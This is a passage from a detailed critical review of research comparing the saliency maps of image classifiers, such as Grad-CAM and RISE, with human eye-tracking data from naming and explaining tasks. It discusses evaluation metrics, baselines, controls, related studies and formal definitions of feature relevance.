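| Map used to predict people's gaze | Pearson | KL |
|---|---|---|
| One other viewer's gaze on the same photograph | 0.53 | 6.19 |
| A soft blob in the centre | 0.38 | 1.24 |
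| A gaze map from a different photograph | 0.20 | 6.12 |
| A uniform map | 0.00 | 2.09 |

A real person's gaze map scores best under Pearson correlation, but it scores worst under KL divergence because one person's map is mostly zeros. The blob in the centre scores best under KL, even though it contains no information about the photograph.

The blob does well because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle and viewers tend to look there anyway. The same problem arises when people are recognising objects. In *Debiasing Central Fixation Confounds Reveals a Peripheral "Sweet Spot" for Human-like Scanpaths*, Pan, Yonekura and Kuniyoshi (2026) trained models that process one part of an image after another, and compared the models' sequences of fixations with those of people recognising small, object-centred images. A rule that placed all twelve fixations at the centre outscored every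 trained model they list on two of their four measures. Pan and colleagues recommend reporting such a baseline by default and subtracting its score.

Qi and colleagues report no centre baseline. A shared bias toward the centre of the image probably raises their scores in both tasks, at least for photographs with the object in the middle. It is less likely to have produced the difference between the tasks. People often look first near the centre of a photograph, and the human maps for classification consist largely of first looks, so the bias could well have raised the classification scores more.

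### Controls that would separate spread from content

The spread of fixations is a more serious concern for the task effect. Explainers looked for far longer than the second or so that naming took, so their maps almost certainly include more fixations and cover more of the photograph. At two or three fixations per person, 61 people would make about 120 to 180 fixations on each photograph during naming, divided between the maps for the two strategies. That is probably enough to avoid very patchy maps, so the maps for the two tasks are likely to differ more in spread than in patchiness.

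One control, used by Kaspar and König, is to repeatedly draw equal numbers of fixations at random and make the maps from those. This removes differences in patchiness but not in extent, since a hundred fixations all over a horse still cover more of it than a hundred on its head. Using only the first fixation on each photograph would also remove the extra viewing time. When Müller and colleagues did this to compare spontaneous gaze with deliberate pointing by gaze, the overlap barely changed, from 0.55 to 0.58, so those two tasks already agreed from the first fixation. It is unknown whether naming and explaining also agree that early.

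Researchers can control for extent by making every map highlight the same share of the image. Müller and colleagues kept only the brightest 5% of each map, so the Dice score was the fraction of this area that two maps had in common. Two such areas placed at random would overlap by 5% on average.

When people drew around the part that made a landscape picture a desert or a wheat field, their drawings together covered 61% of the image on average. These drawings correlated with Grad-CAM at 0.55, compared with 0.30 for spontaneous gaze. But the brightest 5% of the drawings and of the Grad-CAM maps overlapped by only 0.06, about what chance would give. The overlap for gaze was 0.13, which was not significantly different. The drawings therefore resembled the saliency maps much more than gaze did by correlation, but not by overlap. A 5% threshold discards most of a broad explanation map, so it would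 be sensible to try several thresholds.

Agreement between viewers also limits every score. If people agree less about where to look when naming than when explaining, or if their naming maps are noisier, the highest score a saliency map can reach is lower for naming. Suppose that maps from two separate groups of the same size correlate with each other at 0.60 for naming and 0.96 for explanation. A saliency map that correlates at 0.45 with the naming maps and 0.57 with the explanation maps seems to resemble the explanation maps more. Dividing each score by the square root of the matching between-group correlation, the usual correction for noisy measurement, gives 0.58 in both cases.

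*Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) measured viewers' agreement on each image as the average Pearson correlation between pairs of viewers, then checked whether its model's similarity to people merely rose and fell with that agreement. *Evaluating Cross-Subject and Cross-Device Consistency in Visual Fixation Prediction* (2025) reports that viewers' fixations tend to be more consistent in simple scenes. Measuring agreement separately for each task would show how closely a model could match the human maps from the naming task.

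Measured agreement depends on how the fixations are blurred. Agrawal, Hollmann and Kümmerer (2026), in *Raising the Ceiling*, built a gaze map from all viewers but one and tested how well it predicted the person left out. The common practice of blurring every fixation by one degree of visual angle did so badly that they cut it off in most of their graphs. Their method narrows the blur where fixations cluster and widens it where they are sparse. It also adds general tendencies, such as looking at the centre, and the predictions of a gaze model.

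On one benchmark, the leading gaze model scored 89.7%, where the score is the chance that a map gives a fixated point a higher value than another point. The old estimate of human agreement was 88.3%, so the model seemed to predict viewers better than other viewers did. The new method raised that estimate to 90.0%, above the model's score. Agrawal and colleagues also warn against testing a pooled map on the fixations that went into it, because each fixation then helps to predict itself.

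Qi and colleagues used a fixed blur of half a degree for all their human attention maps. The best blur for a tight cluster of fixations on the horse's head probably isn't the best for fixations scattered over its whole body. Changing the blur would change the similarity scores, because they compare the saliency map with the blurred human map.

A fourth control computes a shuffled score by comparing each saliency map with gaze on other photographs. If the horse's saliency map also matches explainers' gaze on lemons and harps better than namers' gaze on them, that part of the advantage has nothing to do with the horse. This is a good check on general habits such as looking at the centre, but subtracting the shuffled score from the real one doesn't fully remove the effect of spread. In the nine-cell example, a single gaze cell placed at random has an average cosine of 0.22 with the outline of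 the horse, and four random cells have 0.44. Subtracting these from the real scores of 0.50 and 1.00 leaves 0.28 for the glance and 0.56 for the long look, even though all the gaze fell on the horse both times. Dividing the real score by the shuffled score gives 2.25 in both cases.

Qi and colleagues report none of these four controls, although their gaze data would allow all of them. Matching area and measuring agreement separately in each task would be the most informative. If the advantage of explaining then disappeared, it would have come mostly from how much of the image people looked at. Otherwise, the saliency maps' brightest regions would lie closer to where explainers concentrated their gaze.

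### The object outline as a competitor

Qi and colleagues included one baseline that contains no information about the model. It is an object mask, made by outlining the object by hand and giving everything inside the outline the same value. They compared these masks and the three kinds of saliency map with the attention maps of explorative explainers.

The mask matched human attention better than Grad-CAM did ($t(159) = 13.28$ for cosine, 9.48 for KL). It did not differ significantly from ordinary RISE on either score ($p = .347$ and $.130$), and PCB-corrected RISE matched human attention better than the mask did ($t = 5.67$ and 7.18). If the cosine differences follow a bell curve, the mask was closer than Grad-CAM on about 85% of the photographs, and PCB-corrected RISE was closer than the mask on about two thirds.

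For two of the three XAI methods, then, the saliency maps resemble explainers' attention no more than a map that simply highlighted the whole object would. These saliency maps may still be right about the model, which may well rely on the object. But their similarity to human attention gives no reason to think that they pick out the same features within the object as people do.

Qi and colleagues conclude from the third comparison that covering the object cannot fully account for the match between PCB-corrected RISE and human attention, and that people attend to important features rather than simply following the object's outline. The second point is plausible, but a flat mask is a rather weak baseline. It has a hard edge and uniform brightness, whereas a human attention map is soft and usually has peaks. Any fixation just outside the edge also falls on a zero, which KL penalizes heavily.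 A smooth map could therefore score better than the mask without containing better information about features. A fairer baseline would be a mask blurred as much as the human maps, or one that is brightest in the middle of the object and fades outwards.

Qi and colleagues plot the mask's average similarity to people as a reference line for both tasks and both strategies, but they report statistical tests only for explorative explainers. They could test the task effect directly by checking whether the mask's similarity to people rises from classifying to explaining, and by how much. If it rose as much as the saliency maps' similarity, that would mean the task effect can arise without a model. If the saliency maps' similarity rose more, that would be evidence that the maps share something with explainers beyond covering the object.

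### Why RISE came closer to people than Grad-CAM

Qi and colleagues offer a causal explanation for why both versions of RISE matched human attention better than Grad-CAM. RISE maps show the effects of changes to the image that anyone could observe, whereas Grad-CAM relies on gradients inside the network. They cite research that people's explanations emphasise observable causes, and suggest that human attention during explanation works more like RISE. They also suggest that maps like RISE's may be easier for users to understand, but leave testing this to future work.

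This argument has two problems. RISE also matched people better than Grad-CAM did when they were only naming the object, so the ranking isn't specific to explaining. And Grad-CAM is not obviously less causal than RISE in ResNet-50. It also measures the effect of an intervention, but on the network's features instead of the pixels. Before ReLU, each cell of its map gives the amount by which the label's score would change if the network's responses at that location were set to zero.

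The rival explanation is that the scores favour the shape of RISE maps. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, which can leave large areas of a map completely dark, whereas much of the background in a rescaled RISE map may keep some brightness. In the nine-cell photograph, a saliency map with only the head cell bright has a cosine of 0.50 with gaze on the whole horse, and a KL of 25.6. If the other eight cells are half as bright as the head, the cosine rises to 0.72 and KL drops to 0.74. Pearson stays at 0.40 because the map has gained no information about where the horse is.

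Resolution may also contribute. Qi and colleagues shrank the images to 217 × 217 pixels, for which the last feature maps of a standard ResNet-50 measure only 7 × 7 cells. Grad-CAM simply enlarges a single map of that size. The original RISE masks start from an equally coarse grid, but RISE averages thousands of randomly shifted masks, so its maps can vary more finely.

Liu and colleagues provide some evidence that smoothing alone can make a saliency map look more like a human attention map. They worked with two object detectors, programs that locate things such as cars in a street scene, and used training to find the amount of blur that made the maps best match human attention. For YOLO-v5s, blur alone raised the Pearson correlation with human maps from 0.36 to 0.67. For Faster R-CNN, it raised the correlation from 0.54 to 0.64 but worsened another score, the root mean square error.

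Their results for image classifiers fit the rival explanation less well. In those classifiers, training blurred the gradients but barely changed the final map, so blurring a finished Grad-CAM map may not be enough to close the gap with RISE. However, these maps came from a modified method that keeps the gradient at each location, while ordinary Grad-CAM averages the gradient across locations. The finding therefore doesn't show whether blurring would close the gap for the maps that Qi and colleagues used.

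The advantage of PCB-corrected RISE over ordinary RISE fits both explanations. Both versions hide parts of the image, so the use of perturbations cannot explain the difference. The correction may estimate each pixel's effect more accurately, as the causal explanation would require, or it may only remove random blotches that no human map would share.

To find out, researchers could blur all the maps to the same degree and then give them the same set of brightness values, so that the brightest pixel has the same value in every map, as does the next brightest, and so on. Bylinskii and colleagues mention this second step, histogram matching, as a way to prepare gaze predictions for a benchmark. After both steps, the maps would differ mainly in where they are bright, and if RISE still scored higher, it would be much harder to attribute that to smoothness or spread. The test would also need more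 XAI methods, including gradient methods with smooth maps and perturbation methods with sharp ones. When the comparison is only between Grad-CAM and two versions of RISE, the difference in method type may coincide with a difference in smoothness.

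## Whether the task effect holds for other images, models and measures of attention

The evidence for the task effect so far comes from the gaze of one group of people. The effect held when other researchers used a second classifier and another XAI method with the same recordings. None of the other studies described here asked new participants both to classify and to explain the same images and then compared their attention during each task with saliency maps. But these studies use different images, models and ways of recording attention, and some of their results suggest where the effect might weaken.

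### A second classifier on the same gaze data

Liu and colleagues compared Qi and colleagues' gaze data with saliency maps for two classifiers, ResNet-50 and Xception. Both are convolutional networks, but Xception filters each feature map separately before combining them. They made the maps with Grad-CAM and with Grad-CAM++, a variant that ignores negative gradients and gives each cell's gradient its own weight before averaging. With both methods, the maps were closer to where people looked while explaining than to where they looked while classifying. Neither method's maps were clearly closer to human gaze than the other's.

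This removes some doubts about the original result. The comparison covers only the 144 photographs from ImageNet, so the horses and sofas, whose labels may not have fitted the network, can't have produced the difference. Liu and colleagues also appear to have made a single human attention map per task from all participants. If so, almost the same number of people contributed to the maps for each task, whereas Qi and colleagues' groups differed greatly in size.

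But it doesn't show that other people would behave the same way. If these participants explained unusually thoroughly, perhaps because of the elephant example, that would affect both studies equally. Both classifiers also learned from ImageNet, and Grad-CAM++ is closely related to Grad-CAM. Liu and colleagues report no significance test for the difference between the tasks.

Training the XAI method to imitate gaze from the explanation task raised the correlation above 0.7 on photographs outside the training set. The paper gives no such value for the classification task. If gaze from the classification task is still harder to match after the method is trained on it, part of the task effect comes from the human maps and would appear with almost any saliency map.

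### Gaze, pointing and drawing on 60 scenes

Müller and colleagues tested new participants on very different images. The 25 participants, aged 20 to 64, sorted 60 scenes into six categories by pressing keys. Twenty scenes contained one defining object, a lighthouse or a windmill, twenty were offices and dining rooms, and twenty were deserts and wheat fields. The researchers had trained the classifier, ResNet-152, on 365 kinds of scene. They used Grad-CAM to make a saliency map for the correct category, even if the network predicted another one.

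Every participant went through the scenes three times. In the first block, they only had to press the correct key while the researchers recorded their spontaneous gaze. In the second, they also looked deliberately at the areas most relevant to their decision, which the researchers call gaze-pointing. In the third, they pressed the key and then outlined the relevant area with the mouse.

The table shows how well each kind of human attention map matched Grad-CAM. Overlap is the Dice score for the brightest 5% of each map (about 0.05 by chance), and correlation is the Pearson correlation.

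| Human attention map | Overlap, objects | Overlap, indoor scenes | Overlap, landscapes | Correlation, objects | Correlation, indoor scenes | Correlation, landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous gaze | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Gaze-pointing | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Drawing | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

For lighthouses and windmills, the drawings overlapped with Grad-CAM significantly more than either kind of gaze did. They overlapped with Grad-CAM almost as much as with people's spontaneous gaze (0.53 against 0.57). The drawings' greater overlap with Grad-CAM can't be due to their size, because the overlap score gives every map the same area. Müller and colleagues report that even without that limit, the areas did not differ significantly. All the drawings of an object together covered 14% of the image on average, compared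 with 11% for spontaneous gaze and 9% for gaze-pointing.

The areas people deliberately mark as relevant can therefore resemble a saliency map more than the areas they look at, even when the marked areas cover no more of the image. But the participants drew almost only the object, whereas they also looked at things like boats near a lighthouse. Their drawings were close to object masks, so the match shows only that Grad-CAM usually highlights the object. On lighthouses and windmills, Grad-CAM tended to highlight the lower part, while people looked at and drew the more distinctive upper part.

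The results for indoor scenes come closest to the pattern that Qi and colleagues found. Grad-CAM overlapped significantly less with spontaneous gaze than with either deliberate task. Müller and colleagues suggest that one object can be enough to recognise a room, but people may look at several when they have to point out what is relevant. For example, someone might recognise an office from the person sitting in it, but also look at the printer when asked to point.

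In landscapes, overlap was low for all three tasks and did not differ significantly between them. Some participants outlined nearly all the sand in a desert and others a small patch of it. The correlations are highest for drawing in every type of scene.

Results also varied within scene types. Dining rooms gave results like those for objects, because attention settled on the table, while offices gave results like those for landscapes. The results may depend on whether the relevant area is compact and easy to identify. Most of Qi and colleagues' photographs show a compact, easily identified object, such as a lemon or a harp, so their result may not extend to images without one.

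### Why pointing is not the same as explaining

Müller and colleagues' study can't directly confirm or refute the task effect, because it had no explanation task. Both gaze tasks ended with the same choice among six categories. Gaze-pointing is closer to explaining than spontaneous gaze is, because its instructions were to attend to what is relevant. If that intention were enough to bring gaze closer to a saliency map, gaze-pointing should have matched Grad-CAM better than spontaneous gaze did on lighthouses and windmills, the scenes most like Qi and colleagues' photographs. Its overlap with Grad-CAM was instead slightly lower, at 0.37 against 0.40, but the difference was not significant.

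Gaze-pointing also covered barely more of the image than spontaneous gaze did (19% compared with 17%, over all 60 scenes). So perhaps writing an explanation brings gaze closer to saliency maps mainly because it makes people look longer and more widely. But the tasks also have different goals, since gaze-pointing is meant to show what led people to answer "lighthouse", while the written explanation is meant to teach a child what a lighthouse is.

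Spontaneous gaze was also not quite the same as gaze during naming. Participants had to remember which of six keys to press, and they took 2.1 seconds on average to respond, about twice as long as Qi and colleagues' participants took to name an object. Müller and colleagues had worried that many fixations would reflect the search for the right key. Some fixations probably came after people had recognised the scene.

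The later fixations made little difference, however. When Müller and colleagues used only the first fixation, with every map covering the same area, the overlap with Grad-CAM went from 0.24 to 0.26 for spontaneous gaze and from 0.26 to 0.25 for gaze-pointing. The longer looking in Qi and colleagues' explanation task might also have had little effect on the match if their maps had covered equal areas. But two seconds of sorting scenes is weak evidence about people typing an explanation.

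The order of the tasks was fixed here too, so participants had already seen each scene when they pointed. They may have returned to places they had looked at before, which would have made the two kinds of gaze more alike and hidden any benefit of pointing.

### Free viewing gives the widest gaze

Free viewing offers another way to distinguish looking widely from looking at what is relevant. Yang and colleagues recorded free viewing of the same 160 photographs that Qi and colleagues used. On average, the 20 participants' gaze was more focused when they explained than when they viewed freely, and the mean difference was about 1.1 times its standard deviation across participants. During free viewing, people looked more often at things unrelated to the object's label.

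Together, the two studies suggest that gaze is narrowest when people name an object, wider when they explain the name, and widest when they just look (free viewing). If saliency maps match wide gaze whatever its purpose, they should match gaze during free viewing even better than gaze during explanation. If relevance matters too, they should match gaze during explanation best. Yang and colleagues did not compare their free-viewing maps with saliency maps, but the recordings would allow this test.

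The test would need care because free viewing always came first, so some of the difference may come from the narrowing that Kaspar and König found with repeated viewing. Free viewing also lasted exactly five seconds, while explainers had no time limit.

Yang and colleagues then recruited 42 more explainers, for a total of 62. These seem to be the same people as in Qi and colleagues' study, because the ages, the number of women and the split into 47 explorative and 15 focused explainers all match. The benchmark Yang and colleagues built from these recordings is therefore probably not independent evidence about how people explain. If they are the same people, about a third of Qi and colleagues' explainers had already viewed every photograph for five seconds at some point before explaining it.

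In their benchmark, Yang and colleagues trained a model to predict where explainers would look, given a photograph and a label. They first trained it on a large collection of free-viewing gaze data, keeping only the fixations that fell on a particular object. Before the model had learned from any explainers, its predictions correlated with the explainers' maps at 0.73. Training on explainers' gaze raised this to 0.88. Much of where explainers look can therefore be predicted from where people look on an object when they haven't been asked to explain anything.

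They used this model to predict human attention maps for 1,000 other ImageNet photographs, each from a different category. RISE came closer to these predictions than Grad-CAM did, which agrees with Qi and colleagues' ranking. This extends the ranking to many more objects, but only for the explanation task, and it relies on predicted human maps.

### Clinicians' gaze and other types of network

Classifying and explaining are harder to separate in medicine. Müller and colleagues review studies that recorded where radiologists looked while describing X-rays aloud as part of their ordinary work. A radiologist has to decide what an X-ray shows and describe the evidence, so her gaze serves both purposes.

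The content of the image also matters. In one reviewed study, saliency maps matched radiologists' gaze better on abnormal chest X-rays than on normal ones. Müller and colleagues suspect that an abnormality gives both the radiologist and the classifier a definite area to focus on. A healthy chest, like a desert scene, has no single spot that identifies it.

Another study in the review compared saliency maps with the regions that people had outlined on photographs of skin diseases. The two agreed poorly when the photographs included lips, hair or fingernails, because the classifier had relied on these body parts instead of the condition of the skin. The low similarity was useful because it revealed this fault, which a map of everything a dermatologist would mention in an explanation would have hidden.

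*Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) compared several types of network with human gaze on bird photographs, chest X-rays and pictures of facial expressions. Convolutional networks gave broad maps that correlated well with human attention in general settings. Vision transformers' maps often focused on small details that distinguish one class from another. Vision Mamba, a type of network that processes image patches as a sequence, did well on the medical images. On natural images, its maps overlapped almost completely with the areas people looked at but hardly correlated with how much they looked at each. An almost even map could give the same result, because it would cover all of those areas without showing which ones people looked at most.

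These differences can't be attributed to the networks alone, because each type was tested with its own XAI methods. The maps for the convolutional networks came from Grad-CAM and two related methods, while those for the other two came from methods that trace the score back through the layers. Qi and colleagues found that the choice of method considerably changes the similarity even for a single network. A fair test would apply one method, such as RISE, to all the networks.

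Stefani and colleagues also explain the label the network chose, whereas Müller and colleagues explain the correct one. If a network mistakes one bird for another, its map shows evidence for a label that no human viewer had in mind. Stefani and colleagues also have only one gaze map per image, so their comparison can't show whether a different human task would have changed which network seemed most human-like.

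### Attention weights are not saliency maps

Research on vision transformers often uses a third kind of heatmap, which shows the attention weights inside the network. The network turns each image patch into a list of numbers and adds one more list, a summary token, which collects information from the patches. In every layer it calculates how much the summary token should take from each patch. For patch $j$, the weight is

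$$a_j=\frac{\exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{D})}{\sum_m \exp(q\cdot k_m/\sqrt{D})}$$

where $q$ is a list of $D$ numbers computed from the summary token, $k_j$ is a list of the same length computed from the patch, and the sum runs over all the tokens. The weights add up to 1, and arranged on the grid of patches they form what researchers call an attention map.

Suppose the patch showing a horse's head has a value of 2 for $q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{D}$, and three background patches have a value of 0. If we leave out the summary token itself, the horse's head gets a weight of 0.71 and each background patch gets about 0.10. The summary token therefore takes in a lot of information from the horse's head at this layer, but that information could have raised the score for "horse", lowered it or made no difference. The formula also contains no label, so the weights, unlike a Grad-CAM map, are the same for every label.

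DINO is a vision transformer that learned from images without labels. *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (Dallain, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that DINO's attention maps resemble human gaze, but does not measure the resemblance itself. If those findings are right, a network can produce gaze-like heatmaps without having learned any labels, so similarity to gaze would be poor evidence that a heatmap shows why a classifier chose a label.

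Dallain and colleagues tested whether DINO's attention weights could be used to find useful parts of an image. They uncovered a square of 48 × 48 pixels around the point with the highest weight, then another around the next highest point, up to ten squares. After each step, a classifier built on DINO classified the image from the visible squares alone. Accuracy rose faster than with randomly placed squares.

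They also used other heatmaps to choose the squares, including those from UNISAL, a model trained to predict where people look. Earlier research had found UNISAL's maps closer to human gaze than DINO's, but they were less useful for classification. On 10,000 ImageNet photographs, accuracy was about 5% higher with DINO's weights. DINO's weights also gave better results when a separate ResNet-50 was given only the first square, so the advantage was not limited to DINO's own classifier.

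This doesn't show how well explainers' gaze would perform. The version of UNISAL that Dallain and colleagues used was trained on the gaze of people watching videos, who were not explaining a label and may have looked at whatever caught their eye. DINO also had the advantage of being trained on ImageNet. A more direct test would use gaze from Qi and colleagues' two tasks to choose the squares, with the same number of squares for each task.

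Researchers can also train attention weights to resemble gaze, as *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* did with a vision transformer. For comparison, the researchers trained a control copy on the same human fixation maps, shuffled among the images. General habits such as looking at the centre would therefore affect both copies, but only the copy trained on unshuffled maps could learn what people look at in a particular image. Neither copy can show how closely an ordinary classifier's attention resembles people's, because both were trained on human gaze.

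### Vision-language models and knowing what to look for

Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language models, which answer questions about images, in *HumanVQA*. They tested people under four conditions, showing them an image for either 80 milliseconds or as long as they wanted, and the question either only after the image or both before and after it. Nobody had to explain an answer, but the study shows how much a comparison between people and models can depend on the task people are given.

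To compare errors instead of heatmaps, Kang and colleagues gave 20 models the same 960 questions and checked which group of people tended to get the same ones wrong. Six of the models process the image and the text separately. Their errors overlapped most with those of people who had only glimpsed the image, though for five of the six the overlap was no more than their low accuracy would predict. The other 14 models process the image and the question together, and the errors of 11 of them overlapped most with those of people who took their time. For the strongest models, accuracy alone did not explain the overlap. So the choice of human condition matters even when the comparison doesn't involve gaze.

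Kang and colleagues also compared human gaze with model heatmaps in a small test that they call preliminary. They recorded the gaze of 20 participants with a webcam and made maps for four models by hiding random parts of the image. Like PCB-corrected RISE, their method divides by how often each pixel was visible. In their examples, the maps were broad for the two models that process image and text separately and more concentrated for the two that process them together. Gaze was likewise broad among people who did not yet know the question and more concentrated among those who had read it first.

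However, they measured only how much of the image each map covered, so a narrow saliency map in one corner and a narrow gaze map in the opposite corner would count as similar. The contrast between the two types of model was also less clear in a larger set of eleven models. Two versions of Qwen2.5 had the narrowest maps, and the other nine models showed no consistent difference between the types. The webcam was also less precise than a laboratory eye tracker. Its calibration allowed errors of up to four degrees, compared with one degree in Qi and colleagues' study.

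Qi and colleagues' explainers looked at more of the image than the classifiers did, but they had also read the correct label before they saw the photograph. Knowing in advance what to look for probably didn't make them look at more of the image, because in Kang and colleagues' examples, people who had read the question first looked at less of it. The longer viewing time or the need to describe several parts is a likelier cause. This evidence is indirect. A question can send people to one small detail, unlike the label "horse", and people who don't yet know the question have a reason to inspect everything.

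Knowing the answer may still change what people mark as relevant. Müller and colleagues describe an experiment in which people used the mouse to sharpen parts of a blurred picture to answer questions about it. The sharpened areas helped new participants most when the people who chose them had known the answer but had not seen the sharp picture. A label may likewise have helped Qi and colleagues' explainers choose better places to look, even if it didn't make them look more widely.

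## The argument that saliency maps mark every relevant feature

Qi and colleagues use the task effect to argue about what saliency maps contain. In premises, the argument runs like this:

1. To name an image, a person needs only enough evidence to settle on a label.
2. To explain the name, a person attends to all the relevant evidence.
3. Saliency maps resemble the attention of people who explain more than that of people who name.
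4. So saliency maps mark all the features relevant to the model's decision.

They also claim that the model can use all this information in parallel, and conclude that the finding "demonstrated a fundamental difference between AI and human" in this respect. But a map could mark every relevant feature without showing whether the model used them in parallel, one after another, or not at all.

### How well the premises support the conclusion

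Naming an image probably requires only enough evidence to identify it, since people who looked more widely while naming were slower and not significantly more accurate.

It's less clear that an explanation needs all the relevant evidence. Qi and colleagues note in their introduction that people rarely list every possible cause of an event, and tend to explain why it happened instead of something else. To support the idea that explainers want to be comprehensive, they cite a 1998 monograph on how mothers' speech helps children learn categories. This is evidence about teaching, but their instructions also asked explainers to teach, so the premise may well hold for their task. Even so, 15 of the 62 explainers kept to a small part of the image, and the sample answer about the elephant left out its legs, tail and skin.

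The step to the conclusion has a bigger gap, because a map can match explainers better than namers without marking everything. Suppose four patches of the horse photograph are relevant. A namer looks only at the head, and an explainer looks equally at all four. A saliency map that marks the head and two of the other patches has a cosine similarity of 0.58 with the namer's map and 0.87 with the explainer's. It matches the explainer much better although it misses a quarter of the relevant patches. (A wider gaze can also raise the score by itself, whatever the map marks.)

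The argument also uses "relevant" in two senses. An explainer looks at what people consider relevant to being a horse, while the conclusion is about what is relevant to the output of ResNet-50. These may be the same parts of the photograph, but the argument assumes this, and it would need to be tested.

### Sufficient sets and relevant features

Researchers in formal explainability, who apply logic to classifiers, have an exact definition of relevance that doesn't mention people. Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*, start from a classifier $\kappa$ that gives the label $c$ to an input with feature values $v_1, \dots, v_m$. A set of features $X$ is sufficient if fixing those features guarantees the label, whatever values the others take:

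$$\forall \mathbf{x}:\ \Big(\bigwedge_{i \in X} x_i = v_i\Big) \rightarrow \kappa(\mathbf{x}) = c$$

A sufficient set is minimal if removing any one of its features makes it insufficient. The same input can have minimal sets of different sizes, such as one with two features and another with five. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, necessary if it belongs to all of them, and irrelevant if it belongs to none.

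One of Huang and colleagues' examples is a classifier with four on-off features that outputs 1 when at least two of the first three are on. If all four are on, the minimal sufficient sets are {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}. The fourth feature is irrelevant. The first three are relevant, but none is necessary, because any two of them are sufficient.

The definition is too strict for photographs, because "whatever values the others take" covers every picture that could fill the rest of the frame, including one of a zebra. So researchers divide the image into patches, black out or blur some of them, and count the untouched patches as sufficient if the model's probability for the label stays above a threshold. Which features count as relevant therefore depends on the patch size, the method of hiding patches and the threshold.

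### Two models with the same saliency map

Suppose an image has three patches, and a model gives the label if, and only if, patch 1 or patch 2 is visible. The minimal sufficient sets are {1} and {2}, so patches 1 and 2 are relevant, though neither is necessary, and patch 3 is irrelevant.

There is more than one way to build such a model. Model A checks patch 1 and gives the label if it is there. It checks patch 2 only if patch 1 is missing, so it never uses patch 2 when the whole image is visible. Model B always checks both patches, adds up the evidence and gives the label if the total is at least one.

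RISE, which averages the model's output over random masks, produces the same map for both models. Both give the label whenever patch 1 or patch 2 is visible, so each of those patches scores 1. When patch 3 is visible, the label disappears only if patches 1 and 2 are both hidden. If each patch is visible half the time, this happens a quarter of the time, so patch 3 scores 3/4. After the usual rescaling, the scores are 1, 1 and 0.

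This map correctly marks both relevant patches and leaves the irrelevant one dark, but it cannot show that model A never read patch 2. Testing more masks wouldn't help, because the two models give the same output for every possible mask. Telling them apart would require examining their internal computations, or perhaps timing them, since model A should be slower when patch 1 is missing.

A simpler test is to delete one patch at a time from the full image. No single deletion changes anything, so all three patches seem equally unimportant. Changing one feature of an input can change the label only if that feature is necessary. RISE does better than this test because it hides patches in combination.

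But RISE loses information too. The table adds two models that behave differently from A and B.

| When the model gives the label | RISE, patches 1 and 2 | RISE, patch 3 | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either patch is enough | 1 | 3/4 | 1, 1, 0 |
| It needs both patches | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Each visible patch adds 1/2 to the probability | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1, 1, 0 |

Covering patch 1 has no effect on the first model, makes the second stop giving the label, and halves the label's probability in the third. Predicting what these models do with a partly hidden object requires knowing how each one responds. Their raw scores differ, but Qi and colleagues rescaled every map to run from 0 to 1, which makes the three maps identical, so they would all get the same similarity to any human attention map.

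Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, a review of 68 user studies, describes a general limitation of saliency maps, which can show users where the AI is attending but not what it does with the information. Model A's map does not even show accurately where the model attends, because it is bright on a patch that the model skipped.

Model A resembles a person who recognises a horse from its head and stops looking. If someone then asks her why it is a horse, she may also point to the legs and tail. Those features do help make a horse recognisable, but she didn't use them to recognise this one.

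The claim that the model works in parallel is true for ResNet-50, but the evidence is the network's design, whose last step adds up contributions from every location, as model B does. Qi and colleagues do cite other work on parallel processing to support this claim. The saliency maps add no evidence for it, since a sequential model could produce the same ones. A model that processes everything also doesn't necessarily use more features than a person does, because its output may hardly depend on much of what it processes.

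### When a map does mark every relevant feature

Saliency maps may mark all relevant features even if the comparison with people doesn't establish it. For RISE, there is a more direct argument, which assumes that showing the model more patches never takes the label away. An irrelevant patch then makes no difference in any combination, so its score equals the model's average over all masks. A relevant patch scores above that average, because revealing it never removes the label and adds it in at least one case, when the rest of the patch's minimal set is visible and everything else is hidden. With enough masks, every relevant patch therefore ends up brighter than every irrelevant one.

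But the difference in brightness may be tiny. If any one of five patches is enough for the label, each of the five scores 1 and every irrelevant patch scores 31/32, or about 0.97. Uneven coverage from a limited sample of masks could easily hide that gap.

The assumption that adding patches never lowers a model's confidence is also false for real networks. In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) found that a few patches sometimes give a more confident prediction than the full image. In an artificial example with three patches, a model gives the label when it sees both patches 1 and 2 or neither, but not when it sees only one. All three patches then score 1/2 and the RISE map is blank, even though removing either patch 1 or patch 2 from the full image would lose the label.

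Grad-CAM has a different problem. It estimates how much each location adds to the score, and a location can add something without being relevant. Suppose four cells add 6, 3, 3 and 1 to the score for "horse", and the model chooses that label when the total is at least 6. The minimal sufficient sets are the first cell alone and the second and third together. The fourth cell is in neither set, so it is irrelevant by the definition, but Grad-CAM still marks it faintly.

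Shapley values, another measure of importance, divide the credit for an output among the features by averaging what each one adds across all combinations of the others. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that even exact Shapley values can be zero for a relevant feature and above zero for an irrelevant one. This shows that a sensible measure of importance can miss relevant features, although the proof doesn't cover RISE or Grad-CAM.

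There may be no quick way to find every relevant feature in general. Huang and colleagues proved that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for monotonic classifiers, in which raising a feature's value never lowers the class. No known fast method solves every case of an NP-hard problem. A heatmap that takes seconds to compute can at best approximate the set of relevant features, and researchers have to check how good the approximation is for each network.

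### Many sufficient regions in one photograph

One way to check is to search for the sufficient sets directly. Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) did this in *One Explanation is Not Enough* for VGG, an older convolutional network, using the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. They divided each image into a 7 × 7 grid of patches and looked for minimal sets of patches that kept at least 90% of the model's original confidence. Testing every combination of 49 patches would take too much computation, so they used a beam search, which adds one patch at a time and keeps only the most promising combinations at each step.

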